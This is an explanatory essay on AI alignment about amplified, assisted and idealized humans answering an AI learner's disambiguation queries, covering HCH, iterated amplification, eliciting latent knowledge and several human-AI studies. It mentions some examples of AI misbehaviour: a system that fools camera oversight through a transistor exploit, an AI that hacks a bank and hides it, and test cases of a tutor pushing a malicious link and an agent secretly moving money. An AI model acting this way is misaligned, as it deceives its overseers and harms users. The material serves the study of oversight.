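# Amplified, assisted and idealized humans as answerers of an AI's disambiguation queries

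## Why a learner asks a person, and when the person cannot answer

An AI system that learns a concept from labelled examples will often find several rules that fit all of them. It can then construct a case on which those rules disagree and ask a person to classify it. This question is a disambiguation query, and whoever or whatever supplies the label is the answerer, or "oracle" in the technical literature. Some of these cases are too hard for any unaided person to judge, so researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed stand-ins. A person might answer by working through many small sub-questions, by using evidence and advice from an AI, or after hearing two AIs argue. A person might also deliberate for years, or the system might try to work out what that person would have concluded under ideal conditions. Each of these changes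 who is answering, and a better-informed answerer may no longer be applying the concept of the original person, the unaided human who gave the examples and instructions and whom the learner was trying to follow.

### Rules that fit the same examples

The usual illustration is a story about tanks that is probably untrue. In the version told in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the US Army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did so well on so few photographs that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that all the Soviet tanks stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network had learned to measure brightness. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects decades of retellings that contradict one another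 about what the network was for and what it learned instead, and suggests that the story grew out of a speculative question Edward Fredkin asked at an AI conference in the 1960s.

The story still works as a parable. The rules "Soviet tank" and "bright photograph" classify every training picture identically, so the pictures give no reason to prefer either one. Taylor and colleagues call this inductive ambiguity, meaning that the training data leave the classification of a new case badly under-determined. Their remedy is for the learner to notice the ambiguity and ask a user to label a picture that would resolve it, such as an American tank in sunshine. If the user labels it "American", the learner can rule out brightness.

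In symbols, let H be the set of rules the learner can consider and S the labelled examples so far. The surviving rules, or "version space", are the members of H that agree with every label:

V(S) = { h in H : h(x) = y for every (x, y) in S }

A disambiguation query is a case x on which two members of V(S) differ. Either answer removes at least one of them.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a user who knows how a delivery robot should behave but cannot write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen in what order. At one point, the learner has two candidate formulas left. One requires a delivery at some point after every pickup, and the other also forbids a second pickup before the delivery. The learner shows the user the sequence pickup, pickup, deliver, and the user rejects it, which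 rules out the looser formula. When the learner compared all the rival formulas, it found all 36 targets in the experiments and needed, on average, fewer than seven queries beyond ten initial examples. A simulation that knew the target formula answered these queries, though a human user could probably have judged a three-step sequence too.

A useful query distinguishes between two things the user could plausibly have meant, so some disagreements between rules are not worth asking about. Suppose the tank learner treats brightness as basically the right idea and tries to find the exact threshold. It might show the user blank grey fields at intermediate levels of light. The user, with no idea what is going on, would call them all "not a tank", and the learner would end up with a very precise rule about brightness. *Reliable prediction* describes the same tendency in active learning generally,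 where a learner that looks for the most ambiguous questions may ask people "weird" ones instead of informative ones. Some of the weirdness is hard to avoid, though, because rules that agree on all the ordinary examples tend to disagree on unusual ones.

### "I don't know", and the cautious burrito

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) formalizes the idea as a game called KWIK learning. An adversary secretly picks a target rule from H and then presents cases one at a time. For each case, the learner either predicts a label or outputs ⊥, meaning "I don't know". The learner loses the run if any prediction misses the true value by more than a tolerance ε, and the probability of losing must stay below δ. After outputting ⊥, the learner sees a label and continues, but it may output ⊥ only a limited number of times. If H is finite and the labels are error-free, a simple way to win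 is to compute what every remaining rule outputs for each case. If all the rules agree, the learner gives that answer. If any two disagree, it outputs ⊥, reads the label and deletes the rules that got it wrong.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that H contains the right rule. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk on the same agenda, counts this among the method's main problems, because the real universe will not be one of the hypotheses that fit inside a learner. The second is that the label that follows ⊥ carries information about the right rule, which is easy to accept for a photograph of a tank.

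KWIK learning treats a mistaken "yes" and a mistaken "no" alike, but the two are very different for a system that is about to act. Suppose an AI has to make a burrito, and its designers have shown it five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may well accept a burrito laced with botulinum toxin, because none of the five negative examples was a poisoned burrito. If the designers added one, the rule might still accept a burrito laced with ricin. A conservative concept is meant to save them from having to list every poison. It is a simple concept that covers the known positive examples and as little else as possible. "Exactly these five arrangements of molecules" covers less, but it is not simple, and it would never permit a sixth burrito. In MIRI's sandwich example, the system may wrongly reject some good sandwiches, but it should not accept a toxic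 one.

Taylor and colleagues suggest one way to define such a concept, as the set of instances that count as unambiguously positive. Applied to the surviving rules, this gives an acceptance rule:

accept x only if h(x) = "yes" for every h in V(S)

When the surviving rules disagree about a case, the learner does not accept it, whether or not it then asks about it. How sensible the result is depends on H. If H includes the five-arrangements rule, the learner accepts nothing new. If no rule in H is sensitive to poison, agreement among the rules does not protect against it.

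A learner that follows this rule and never asks anything will be safe, at least if H is adequate, but close to useless, because it accepts little beyond what it has already seen. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves a related result for agents that act round after round and can make irreparable mistakes. In general, such an agent either queries its mentor constantly or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe, although the rate of asking can fall towards zero when the mentor's policy comes from a learnable class. The learner therefore needs to ask, and much depends on the answers.

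### The mirror-image dog

A thought experiment shows how a reply can go wrong. It comes from an online discussion of automated ontology identification, a hypothetical procedure that would learn from questions people find easy and then answer questions they cannot, without ever giving a false "yes". The discussion used the example to argue about what would follow if the procedure could run repeatedly on its own output. A robot is about to operate on a pet dog, and one possible plan would turn the dog's whole body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would look well, and its organs would work. But many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and the dog would starve because a body made of the opposite forms could not live on any food on Earth.

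The learner's examples are all ordinary dogs, for which at least two rules for "healthy" agree: every organ is sound and working, and the dog can go on living on the food available. The two rules give different answers for the mirrored dog, which makes it a very good disambiguation query. But someone who has never heard of molecular handedness would look the dog over and answer that it is healthy. If it died a few days later and she ordered an autopsy, the organs would look normal to her and she still wouldn't know what had been wrong.

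Her answer is a wrong yes, a label that puts a case inside the concept when it belongs outside. She could have abstained by answering "cannot say", but nothing about the dog struck her as doubtful. It would have been better not to ask her. Before the query, one of the surviving rules excluded the plan, so the acceptance rule kept the learner from accepting it. Her label deletes the rule that excluded the plan. Asking her twice would not help either. Li and colleagues have methods for noisy labels, such as averaging many flips of a coin of unknown bias, but her error is not random and she would repeat it every time.

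*Reliable prediction* mentions a strategy that might keep such questions from coming up, which is to draw queries only from a realistic model of the questions that occur. A realistic model of veterinary practice would never produce a mirrored dog, so the learner would neither ask about one nor accept one, which is fine in this case. However, the same filter would also block a strange but excellent new treatment. It is hard to see how to filter more finely without already knowing what the person cares about. For example, moving or turning a dog is harmless and mirroring it is fatal, while a mirrored diamond is as good to its owner as before.

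### What defeats the person

The dog's owner lacked a fact, and so do the people in a case from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. An AI operates a vault that protects a diamond, and people judge each of its plans by the camera footage the plan is predicted to produce. A sufficiently capable AI might find an attack that uses some property of transistors to corrupt the computer's memory, under conditions that look innocent to anyone who does not know the physics. The people fully understand what it means for the diamond to be in the room, but they are wrong about whether it is there.

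Evidence could fix this if somebody has it and the person has reason to believe it. One true sentence about food and molecular handedness would probably have changed the dog owner's answer. The transistor case is harder because perhaps no human knows the relevant physics. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to speed up human science until people can understand the attack. They object that teaching people everything a model has learned from data might take much more computation than training the model did.

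In other cases the person has all the facts but cannot work through them. Many of the vault's action sequences are too complicated for a human to follow. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a machine-written novel that copies its text from an older one. A reader with both books side by side would notice the copying, but without the older book they would have to search a library for it.

Experiments show that help can reduce this kind of failure. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a program to blur every face in her photographs except her own. The one edited photo she supplies also fits programs that blur everyone who is not smiling, or everyone who is not blonde. The photo that would best separate these programs may show a crowd, which is tedious to mark up and easy to get wrong. The paper's tool, Socrates, instead describes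 an imaginary picture of three people and asks which faces should stay clear, with four answers to choose from. Users answered its questions 38% more accurately, and it found the intended program in every task, while earlier methods failed on up to 36% of them. Presumably the users wanted the same things under both methods, so a fair share of the earlier errors must have come from the form of the question.

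*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) reports a similar finding about attention. The robot works out which aspects of a task its human teacher neglected, such as how close a mug of coffee passes to a bystander, and asks the teacher to compare two motions that differ in those aspects. In a user study, a short explanation of what to focus on significantly improved what the robot learned. The robot then models the answer as depending only on the features named in the explanation. This is efficient when those are the right features, but a teacher watching the distance to the bystander may not notice that the mug is tilting.

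In other cases, the person's concept does not settle the answer. If a machine takes the diamond apart atom by atom and puts it back together, the owner may be unable to say whether the diamond is still in the vault. She can know everything about the procedure and have all the time she wants, and still find that nothing she ever meant by "the diamond" decides it. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that human labellers often disagree for this reason. Whether a request is polite, or whether an ambiguous photo shows a cat or a dog, can have no settled answer, and a majority vote hides this. The evidence is indirect for a learner that follows one person, since two labellers may disagree because they have definite but different concepts.

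When a person's concept doesn't settle a case, help cannot uncover an answer. It can give her reasons to extend the concept in one direction, and she may be glad of them, but she would then be closer to making a decision than to reporting what she meant. A faithful answerer would abstain. The acceptance rule still works because it leaves the case out, and a planner meant to keep the diamond safe can choose a plan under which the diamond stays where it is. Christiano and colleagues set border cases aside and restrict themselves to "narrow" questions, arguing that answers to these may be enough to deploy AI safely.

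Actual queries will often mix these troubles. In the dog example, the owner at first lacked a fact. If she had a chemist's training but saw the surgical plan as a table of atomic positions, the trouble would be the amount she had to work through. If she were told plainly that the dog would starve, she could still doubt what "healthy" means, since a laboratory could in principle make mirror-image dog food, and a dog that did well on it would be healthy in some sense. Most owners would refuse the operation without resolving that doubt. The learner cannot tell from a bare label of "healthy" which of these troubles lay behind it, so it doesn't know which kind of help to offer.

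### What the 2016 agenda asked of the human

In the first of the two roles Taylor and colleagues gave the human, the system detects inductive ambiguity and queries the user only when necessary. In their account of KWIK learning, a human provides the correct label for the ambiguous input. Discussing conservative concepts in the same document, they observe that resisting adversarial inputs requires correct labels for many "weird" examples, which humans may find difficult to judge. They do not connect the two points. If disambiguation queries are often weird, the assumption that a human can label them correctly is the part of the scheme that most needs an argument.

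The second role extends consultation from the cases where a system is unsure to its whole objective, which could be to "do what a trusted human would have done, given some time to think". Taylor and colleagues argue that a system that optimized this objective correctly would do no worse than the trusted human would have done with the system's capabilities. They also warn that a careless formalization might reward brain surgery on the trusted human to find out what that person would have done. Another difficulty they list is that it is unclear whether imitation scales to work like designing a new jet engine, where a detailed model of the engineer could be harder to learn than the engineering.

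Asking what a person would say "given some time to think" already replaces the actual person with a hypothetical one. The dog's owner would not have learned about molecular handedness from ten minutes of thought, though she might have from ten years with a chemistry library. By then she might also have changed her mind about what health is, or about what she wants for her dog. The phrase doesn't specify how long she thinks, what help she has, or who or what works out the conclusion she would have reached. Later proposals specify these differently.

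Any such answerer has to pass three tests. The first is whether it can answer at all, which includes getting the mirrored dog right and recognizing when the honest reply is "cannot say". The second is fidelity, the degree to which the answer applies the original person's concept rather than a replacement. An answerer might know all of chemistry and still mean something else by "healthy". The third is how much harm its errors do and how long it takes to answer. Under the acceptance rule, an abstention or a needless refusal may lose the learner a good burrito, whereas a wrong label can delete the one rule that was keeping the poisoned ones out. Time matters because the learner is waiting to act, and a procedure that takes a thousand hours of human work per label is practical only for a learner with very few questions.

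## Splitting the question into parts a person can answer

A dog owner who cannot judge the mirror-image operation as a whole might be able to judge it in parts. She could ask one helper what the dog will eat and another how dogs digest food, then combine their answers. If the helpers can delegate parts of their own questions in the same way, the questions form a tree, and nobody in it has to understand the whole operation. She is then an amplified person, someone who builds an answer from many smaller answers given by people or by models that imitate people.

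### HCH and how to approximate it

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described an extreme version of this in 2016. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions. Whatever Hugh asks it, the machine replies exactly as Hugh would reply if he had the machine to consult. So Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who can consult a further copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely. If H(Q; M) is the answer a person gives to question Q while able to consult a machine M, then HCH is a machine for which

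HCH(Q) = H(Q; HCH) for every question Q

which makes it a fixed point of consultation.

Nobody can build an endless regress of Hughs, but iterated amplification tries to approach it from below. It starts with a model A₀ that imitates a person working alone for a short time. A person then answers harder questions with several copies of A₀ to help, and a new model A₁ learns to imitate the result. The person next works with copies of A₁, and the cycle repeats:

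A₀(Q) imitates H(Q), and Aₙ₊₁(Q) imitates H(Q; Aₙ)

The step with helpers is amplification, and the training step is distillation. Each cycle adds a level to the tree the model imitates. If everyone may ask two sub-questions, a hundred cycles approximate a tree with about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, although only one model has to run. A comment on *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, an account of an early experiment, gives a practical reason for starting with short stretches of work. Researchers can collect far more samples of what a person does in ten minutes than of what a person does in ten years.

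The trainable version can be no more capable than the imitating model. Christiano also thought that using a more cautious person at every point in the tree would make the whole system weaker but more likely to reflect what that person would want. A learner that should accept only clear instances of a concept can tolerate some of that weakness, because a cautious copy of the person will answer "cannot say" when a question is beyond her.

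### The mirrored dog in a tree

Suppose the learner shows the owner the surgical plan and asks whether the resulting dog would be healthy. In a good run, she reasons that a healthy dog has to stay alive, and she asks a copy of herself what this dog will need. The copy lists air, water and food. Air and water are fine, because their molecules are the same as their mirror images. For food, further copies ask what the dog eats (the remains of ordinary animals and plants), how dogs digest protein (enzymes cut it into small units), and whether an enzyme can cut a protein of the opposite handedness. It cannot, because an enzyme has to fit its target, roughly as a glove fits a hand. One more copy notices that the plan reverses the dog's enzymes but not its food. Although no one in the chain has read more than a paragraph, the copies can report back to the owner that the dog will starve.

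This run depended on someone who could find out about enzymes. The owner had never heard of molecular handedness, and a million copies of her would know no more chemistry than she does. Splitting a question makes the work manageable, but the copies can't supply a fact she doesn't know unless some of them have a textbook, a laboratory or the time to learn.

The result also depended on how she divided the question. She could just as naturally have divided it by body part, asking one copy about the heart, another about the liver and a third about the legs. Each copy would find its part normal and say so. Their reports would all be true, but together they would lead her to the same wrong yes she would have given alone, now supported by thirty checks. Nobody would think to ask about the dog's food, because it isn't part of the body, and a shelf of chemistry books wouldn't help because nobody would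 have a reason to open one.

Even asking about food may not be enough. Suppose a copy sends the question "Can a dog digest dog food?" to someone who has not seen the plan, who will answer "Of course". The question needed to mention that the dog is a mirror image, but the copy would have included that only if she already suspected that it mattered.

A standing instruction for every copy to spend one sub-question on what else would have to be true for the answer to be right might help. Such a tree has plenty of labour for this, and any list of what an animal needs includes food, so the instruction would probably catch the problem with the mirrored dog. It would help less with the vault in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, where the attack may rely on physics that nobody would think to list.

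### How much each person sees

The copy who answered "Of course" saw too little of the case. Designers can choose how much each person sees, and discussions of iterated amplification distinguish two versions. Under high-bandwidth oversight, a person has perhaps fifteen minutes to a day to look at as much of the problem as they can. Under low-bandwidth oversight, a person sees only a small piece, a message drawn from a fixed and limited set, and passes anything larger along unread. Christiano speculated that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and that 10³⁰ probably would not. With a vocabulary of ten thousand words, 10⁸ messages is enough for every two-word phrase, and 10³⁰ is enough for phrases of about seven words. Because the set is limited, designers could in principle write down the person's response to each message and replace the person with a lookup table.

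Such severe limits are meant to provide security. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano describes two ways a helper can go bad. A helper who feels a destructive urge on one random day in a million is tolerable, because a large group of copies is very unlikely to contain more than one such helper at a time. A clever argument that persuades the helper to sabotage the work is more dangerous, because if ten copies hear it, all ten will be persuaded. Christiano calls such an input an attack. If the set of possible inputs is small, designers have some chance of checking the person on all of them. The dog owner's error involves no malice, but it is similar because she would repeat it every time. A learner that searches for cases unlike any the person has seen seems more likely than most questioners to stumble on one that reliably confuses people.

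### The impoverished overseer

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI alignment, objects that splitting a question into small pieces loses most of what makes a human answer valuable. A good translator knows far more than she could write down, and she can use that knowledge only when she reads a whole sentence in context, so much of it goes unused if different people each translate a fragment. Wei Dai thinks understanding a request works the same way, because people grasp what someone means by forming a picture of the speaker, largely without knowing how they do it. He adds that someone with a shallow grasp of a language often doesn't notice that a sentence is ambiguous, so a tree of people who each see a few words would take requests too literally without realizing it. Christiano had already conceded part of this, writing that the scheme replaces the original person with an "impoverished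 overseer" who can handle only "the billion most common queries".

For disambiguation queries, this objection concerns fidelity to the owner's concept. Much of her concept of a healthy dog lies in how she reads an actual dog, from its gait or the way it gets up to greet her, and she never had a definition. A tree that collects reports on enzymes, organs and life expectancy may apply a definition made from what the copies could put into words.

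Christiano accepts the loss and proposes to make up for it with outside sources. A tree of limited people could learn to use dictionaries, texts and human experts safely, and could store what it gathers in a form as rich as the task requires. He also separates misunderstanding from bad intent. Wei Dai's example was an AI that, when asked to make money, secretly hacks a bank because it does not know that its user would object. Christiano considers this a failure of competence that a reasonably able system would avoid. He would worry about an AI that hid the hack because it expected the user to correct it. He hopes that a system that stays open to correction can get a fair amount wrong and still improve.

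Christiano thought that even perception might be split into smaller questions. He had played three rounds of a game in which two people argue about a picture in front of a judge who cannot see it. One player says the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then supports this with a claim about two lines that meet at 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may inspect. Christiano thought the honest player could win quite easily. The players follow only one branch of the tree of claims, though, whereas amplification would have to work through the whole tree.

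The dog example is a hard test for these replies. Openness to correction helps when a user can see what an assistant did and object to it. In this example, an answerer's misreading becomes a label, the learner deletes a rule because of that label, and the owner may not find out even at the autopsy. The mistake can be corrected only if the learner keeps its deleted rules and someone has a reason to revisit them. The picture game is more encouraging, but both players could see the whole picture and only the judge could not. It suggests that small checks can confirm a claim made by someone who has seen the whole case, but it doesn't show that they can find the claim in the first place.

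The best outside source on what the owner means by "healthy" is the owner herself. But showing her the whole dog makes her a high-bandwidth person again, who takes in a lot of information at once, including anything that might mislead her. Wei Dai makes a similar point about learning from outside humans in general, where large chunks of information risk corrupting those humans and small chunks don't carry enough. Still, small questions can reveal some of her concept. For example, nearly everyone would answer yes to "Must a healthy dog be able to eat?"

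### A relay and forty books

These arguments leave open how well people can split up thinking in practice. Ought, a research organization, ran an early test between September and November 2018 in which players took turns on programming problems, many of them mathematical. Each player worked for ten minutes, then handed the code and notes to someone who had not seen any of it. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* reports that players solved some of the problems this way, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

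One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Sometimes reading it took the full ten minutes. Things went better when an earlier player had left a self-contained job. On a problem about prime numbers, for example, a newcomer could write a fast test for whether a number is prime without understanding the rest. An organizer thought the relay showed little about the larger question, because the problems, the teams or the software could have caused the trouble. The relay was also a chain, in which each player inherited all the earlier work, whereas in a tree each person receives a question that someone has prepared. Before anyone played, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah had predicted that one candidate problem would take a relay over fifty times as long as it took him, mostly because ten minutes is too short to explain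 anything.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, on a task that is easy to split. They had a version of GPT-3 summarize novels far too long for it to read at once. A fixed procedure cut each book into passages. The model summarized the passages, then summarized batches of those summaries, until one summary remained. Human labellers wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, but they judged each summary only against the passage or batch of summaries it was based on. Collecting the same feedback from people who had read the entire book would have cost over fifty times as much per data point.

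For the evaluation, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. On a seven-point scale, just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a six and over 15% a five. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but were clearly better on average. Whole-book summaries also scored well below the individual steps, since mistakes build up from one step to the next.

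One of the mistakes resembles the dog food question. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The surrounding chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A careful human given the same passage might well have made the same mistake, because nothing in it looks ambiguous. Wu and colleagues also point out that summaries can miss things that build up across many passages, such as slowly growing resentment, because each sign is too minor to include in a chapter summary. However, their tree leaves a record, so a reader who doubts the proposal can trace it back to the original page, whereas the dog's owner could not trace her hunch that the dog looked well.

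### Splitting by machine in 2025 and 2026

Dividing the work has gone very well in mathematics. In the summer of 2025, AI companies announced gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and other groups soon matched it with public models. One of these systems ran many attempts in parallel. In each attempt, a grader criticized the current proof and a solver revised it, for around twenty rounds. The grader and solver both read the entire proof, so this arrangement counts as high-bandwidth, and the grader can point to gaps in the proof.

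Results are much more mixed when people answer the parts. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model split each question into about nine sub-questions on average, answered those it was confident about, sent the remaining fifth to paid online workers, and combined all the answers into a final one. The researchers compared the results with those of people who answered the original questions unaided.

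| Type of question | Unaided people, % correct | With sub-questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of facts to look up | 45 | 55 |
| Reading comprehension on long stories | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Extremely hard specialist questions | 0 | 18.2 |
| Mixed reasoning puzzles | 28.3 | 26.1 |
| Graduate-level science | 50 | 8.3 |
| Is this AI tutor pursuing a hidden goal? | 57 | 0 |
| Is this AI agent sabotaging its task? | 17 | 0 |
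| Is this assistant promoting a falsehood? | 100 | 0 |

The samples are small. The rows on deception rest on at most ten items each, and the 18.2% represents two correct answers. Overall, splitting made no significant difference to accuracy. The workers contributed little to the gain on long stories, because the model sent them almost none of those sub-questions and did just as well without them.

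In one conversation that scored zero, an AI tutor was trying to get its user to click a malicious link while they talked about gardening. The model split this case into ten sub-questions on weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, none of which were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent had secretly moved money to an unauthorized account, and the fourteen sub-questions were about things like spreadsheet columns. As with the organ-by-organ tree, the answers were reasonable but the one question that mattered was missing.

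HCH would not necessarily fail in this way. In HCH, a person splits the question, and someone who wants to know whether a tutor has a hidden motive would be unlikely to start with minor details. Here, a small model split the question and recombined the answers, and people answered only the sub-questions. But iterated amplification eventually hands the splitting to models that imitate people, so the result matters for what those models need to have learned. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to ask about the assistant's behaviour, or showing people the full conversation with suspicious parts highlighted. The second option no longer limits people to small pieces.

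### Wentworth's case against factoring

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks this whole family of proposals faces a problem familiar to anyone who has worked in a company for a few years. Companies have always had strong reasons to divide up thinking well, but they are still bad at it, because good coordination and clean boundaries between jobs are scarce. He calls HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and says it doesn't help much that all the copies would be trying to help, since most real bureaucrats are too. He wrote this in 2022 as a deliberately one-sided rant and said that his considered views were kinder. He also grants that production lines and competitive markets divide work well, but he claims that problems in general do not divide, and that a plan that relies on splitting everything can fail because of a single part that won't split.

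One of Wentworth's examples closely resembles the query setting. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract but doesn't know the law, while her lawyer knows the law but doesn't fully understand what she wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also a legal expert would write a clearly better contract than the pair. He also describes how a tree could fail even if everyone in it means well. A copy far down ignores its question and instead sends up a message about something the person at the top urgently needs to know. If the message is gripping enough, each copy above passes it on. In a very large tree, the messages that reach the top may be the ones copies are most likely to pass on, whether or not they are true.

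Wei Dai, though sceptical of HCH himself, thought that this relied too heavily on human organizations. He argued that, in economic theory, the difficulties of working together come mostly from people having different interests, whereas copies of one person have the same interests. Wentworth answered that startups of about twenty well-meaning people still had plenty of coordination trouble. Another participant supported him with the example of a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another completely, yet spent hours each week negotiating rules until they put a price on each unit of infection risk. Their shared goals had not given them a way to tell one another what things cost.

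Shah replied that a human firm has to teach its procedures to each new employee, whereas a tree that reuses one model has to learn them only once, so it could use far more elaborate ones. He also felt fairly confident that small teams in the real world do better than individuals. Wentworth responded that bureaucracies tend to get worse as they grow, and that the claim that they would improve at enormous sizes needs an argument. He agreed, though, that a small team of copies of himself would do much better than he would alone.

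Wentworth's argument is strongest against a plan to solve all of AI alignment by splitting. An answerer has an easier job because it labels one case at a time, and when a part won't split it can say "cannot say" and leave the learner no worse off. But it has to notice that it is stuck, and neither the organ-by-organ tree nor the gardening questions looked stuck to the people working on them. The contract example is therefore the more troubling part of his case for an answerer, because the owner knows what she cares about in her dog, somebody else knows about enzymes, and neither can easily tell which part of their knowledge the other needs.

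### Whether "healthy" splits any further

Some parts of a question may stay hard however finely people divide it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when people judge whether a new AI system is safe, many of the sub-questions will themselves be matters of judgment, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether a different model is scheming. Existing proposals assume that a person can give a clear and correct answer to each part, but experts are likely to disagree on questions like this one. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, though the paper treats how often that happens as an open question. It adds that answers which share an assumption do not count as separate evidence. Thirty copies who report thirty sound organs are all assuming that a normal-looking body can live on normal food,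 so their reports together provide little more evidence than one report would.

"Does this still count as healthy?" can be a question of this kind. Suppose the mirror-image dog food that a laboratory could in principle make goes on sale. The mirrored dog can now live a long life, as long as the deliveries never stop. A tree of sub-questions could settle all the chemistry and still leave open whether such a dog is healthy. Further sub-questions could compare it with a diabetic dog that does well on insulin, or a dog with allergies that needs a special diet. These cases are easier to think about, though vets and owners would probably still disagree. The question also differs from the cases Bowkis and colleagues have in mind. An experiment is either relevant or not, even if experts get it wrong, whereas the owner's concept of health may not settle whether a dog that depends on imported mirror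 food is healthy. If it does settle this, disagreement among vets doesn't matter, because the learner is trying to follow the owner's concept.

The tree has still helped by turning a table of atomic positions into one sentence that she can consider. It may not even need her answer. Suppose the copy at the top treats health as a list of conditions that must all hold, such as sound organs and the ability to live on food the owner can get. A single "no" then makes the answer "no". If there is no "no" but at least one "cannot say", the answer is "cannot say", and the learner gets a "yes" only when the answer for every condition is "yes". If no mirror food is on sale, the dog fails the food condition, and nobody has to decide the philosophical one. If mirror food is on sale, an honest copy answers "cannot say" on the philosophical condition, and that answer reaches the top as long as no copy along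 the way changes it to "yes". But choosing the conditions, including the one about food, already takes a judgment about what the owner means by "healthy".

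## Giving the person evidence and AI advice

A simpler kind of help is to let the dog's owner answer the whole question herself, with one AI assistant to consult, which makes her an assisted person. She doesn't need to have heard of molecular handedness or to guess that food matters, because the assistant can find out and tell her. But nobody argues against the assistant, so her answer depends a good deal on what it shows her. Experiments on debate often use a one-sided adviser like this as their baseline.

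### What an assistant can show

At the least, the assistant can run a search. For the mirrored dog, the owner would get a page of links, most of them about veterinary surgery and a few about the handedness of proteins. She is unlikely to trust a list of links too much, but she may read the first two and stop. The assistant could also select evidence for her, such as three quotations with their sources. She may then assume that the three cover everything worth knowing, or judge them by how they look. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people reviewed an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims and could open two documents behind each verdict. The documents did not name their sources, and some participants found a passage more credible because it contained statistics.

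If the assistant explained its reasoning, she wouldn't have to work out how a quotation about enzymes applies to a dog's dinner. But people may read the explanation instead of the evidence. Of the participants who got no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% or 57% of those who got one, depending on the type of explanation.

A verdict ("not healthy") gives her an answer to agree with, and a confidence score suggests how firmly to agree. The score is useful only if verdicts with higher scores are more often correct. Warren and colleagues chose their claims so that certainty was unrelated to correctness, yet people accepted 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. They accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts, even though they could have chosen "Do more research" instead. Some of this was probably over-reliance, which means accepting an assistant's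 answer when your own judgment would have been better. The study could not measure over-reliance properly because it had no comparison group without the assistant.

The assistant could also write a critique, a list of faults in an answer that she or another AI has proposed. A feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests that a detailed AI critique can cover a lot of evidence but also influence which issues human supervisors focus on. For example, a critique of the surgical plan that listed eight risks to the dog's joints would lead the dog's owner to think about joints.

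### Fact-checking with and without the AI's opinion

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) compared most of these kinds of help on a single task. CriticGPT, a 2024 model for finding bugs in AI-written code, had outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. A person has little to add when the assistant is better at the whole task. To avoid this problem with earlier critic models, the researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, began by looking for cases where people still had an advantage.

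The task was to decide whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. A majority of three trained fact-checkers set the correct label for each sentence. An AI model split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and the most common verdict became its answer. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with that answer. The AI got 87.7% right. People recruited online, working without the AI, averaged 75.1%, and taking their majority vote on each sentence raised this to 80.6% (84.7% according to the paper's appendix).

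The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 of the sentences. The AI got 60.5% of these right, while the majority vote of unaided people got 71.3%. Using the people's answers for these sentences and the AI's for the rest brought overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same data, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences. This kind of routing can also save money on labels.

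They then tested whether the AI could help people with these hard sentences, even though it was worse at them than the people were. One group worked unaided, and nine others each saw a different selection of the AI's output. Only the search results and selected quotations, shown without reasoning or a verdict, significantly raised accuracy. Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right helps explain why.

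| What people saw | All 280 sentences, % correct | AI's verdict right, % correct | AI's verdict wrong, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |

The "about 45" is calculated from the other figures in its row. People who saw everything did very well when the AI was right and worse than a coin toss when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score also significantly reduced accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong. The reductions from a verdict alone and from reasoning without a verdict were small enough to be due to chance. Search results alone neither helped nor hurt, and neither did a display that argued for both verdicts. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may often have been sound even when the AI drew the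 wrong conclusion from them, which would explain why people could still use them.

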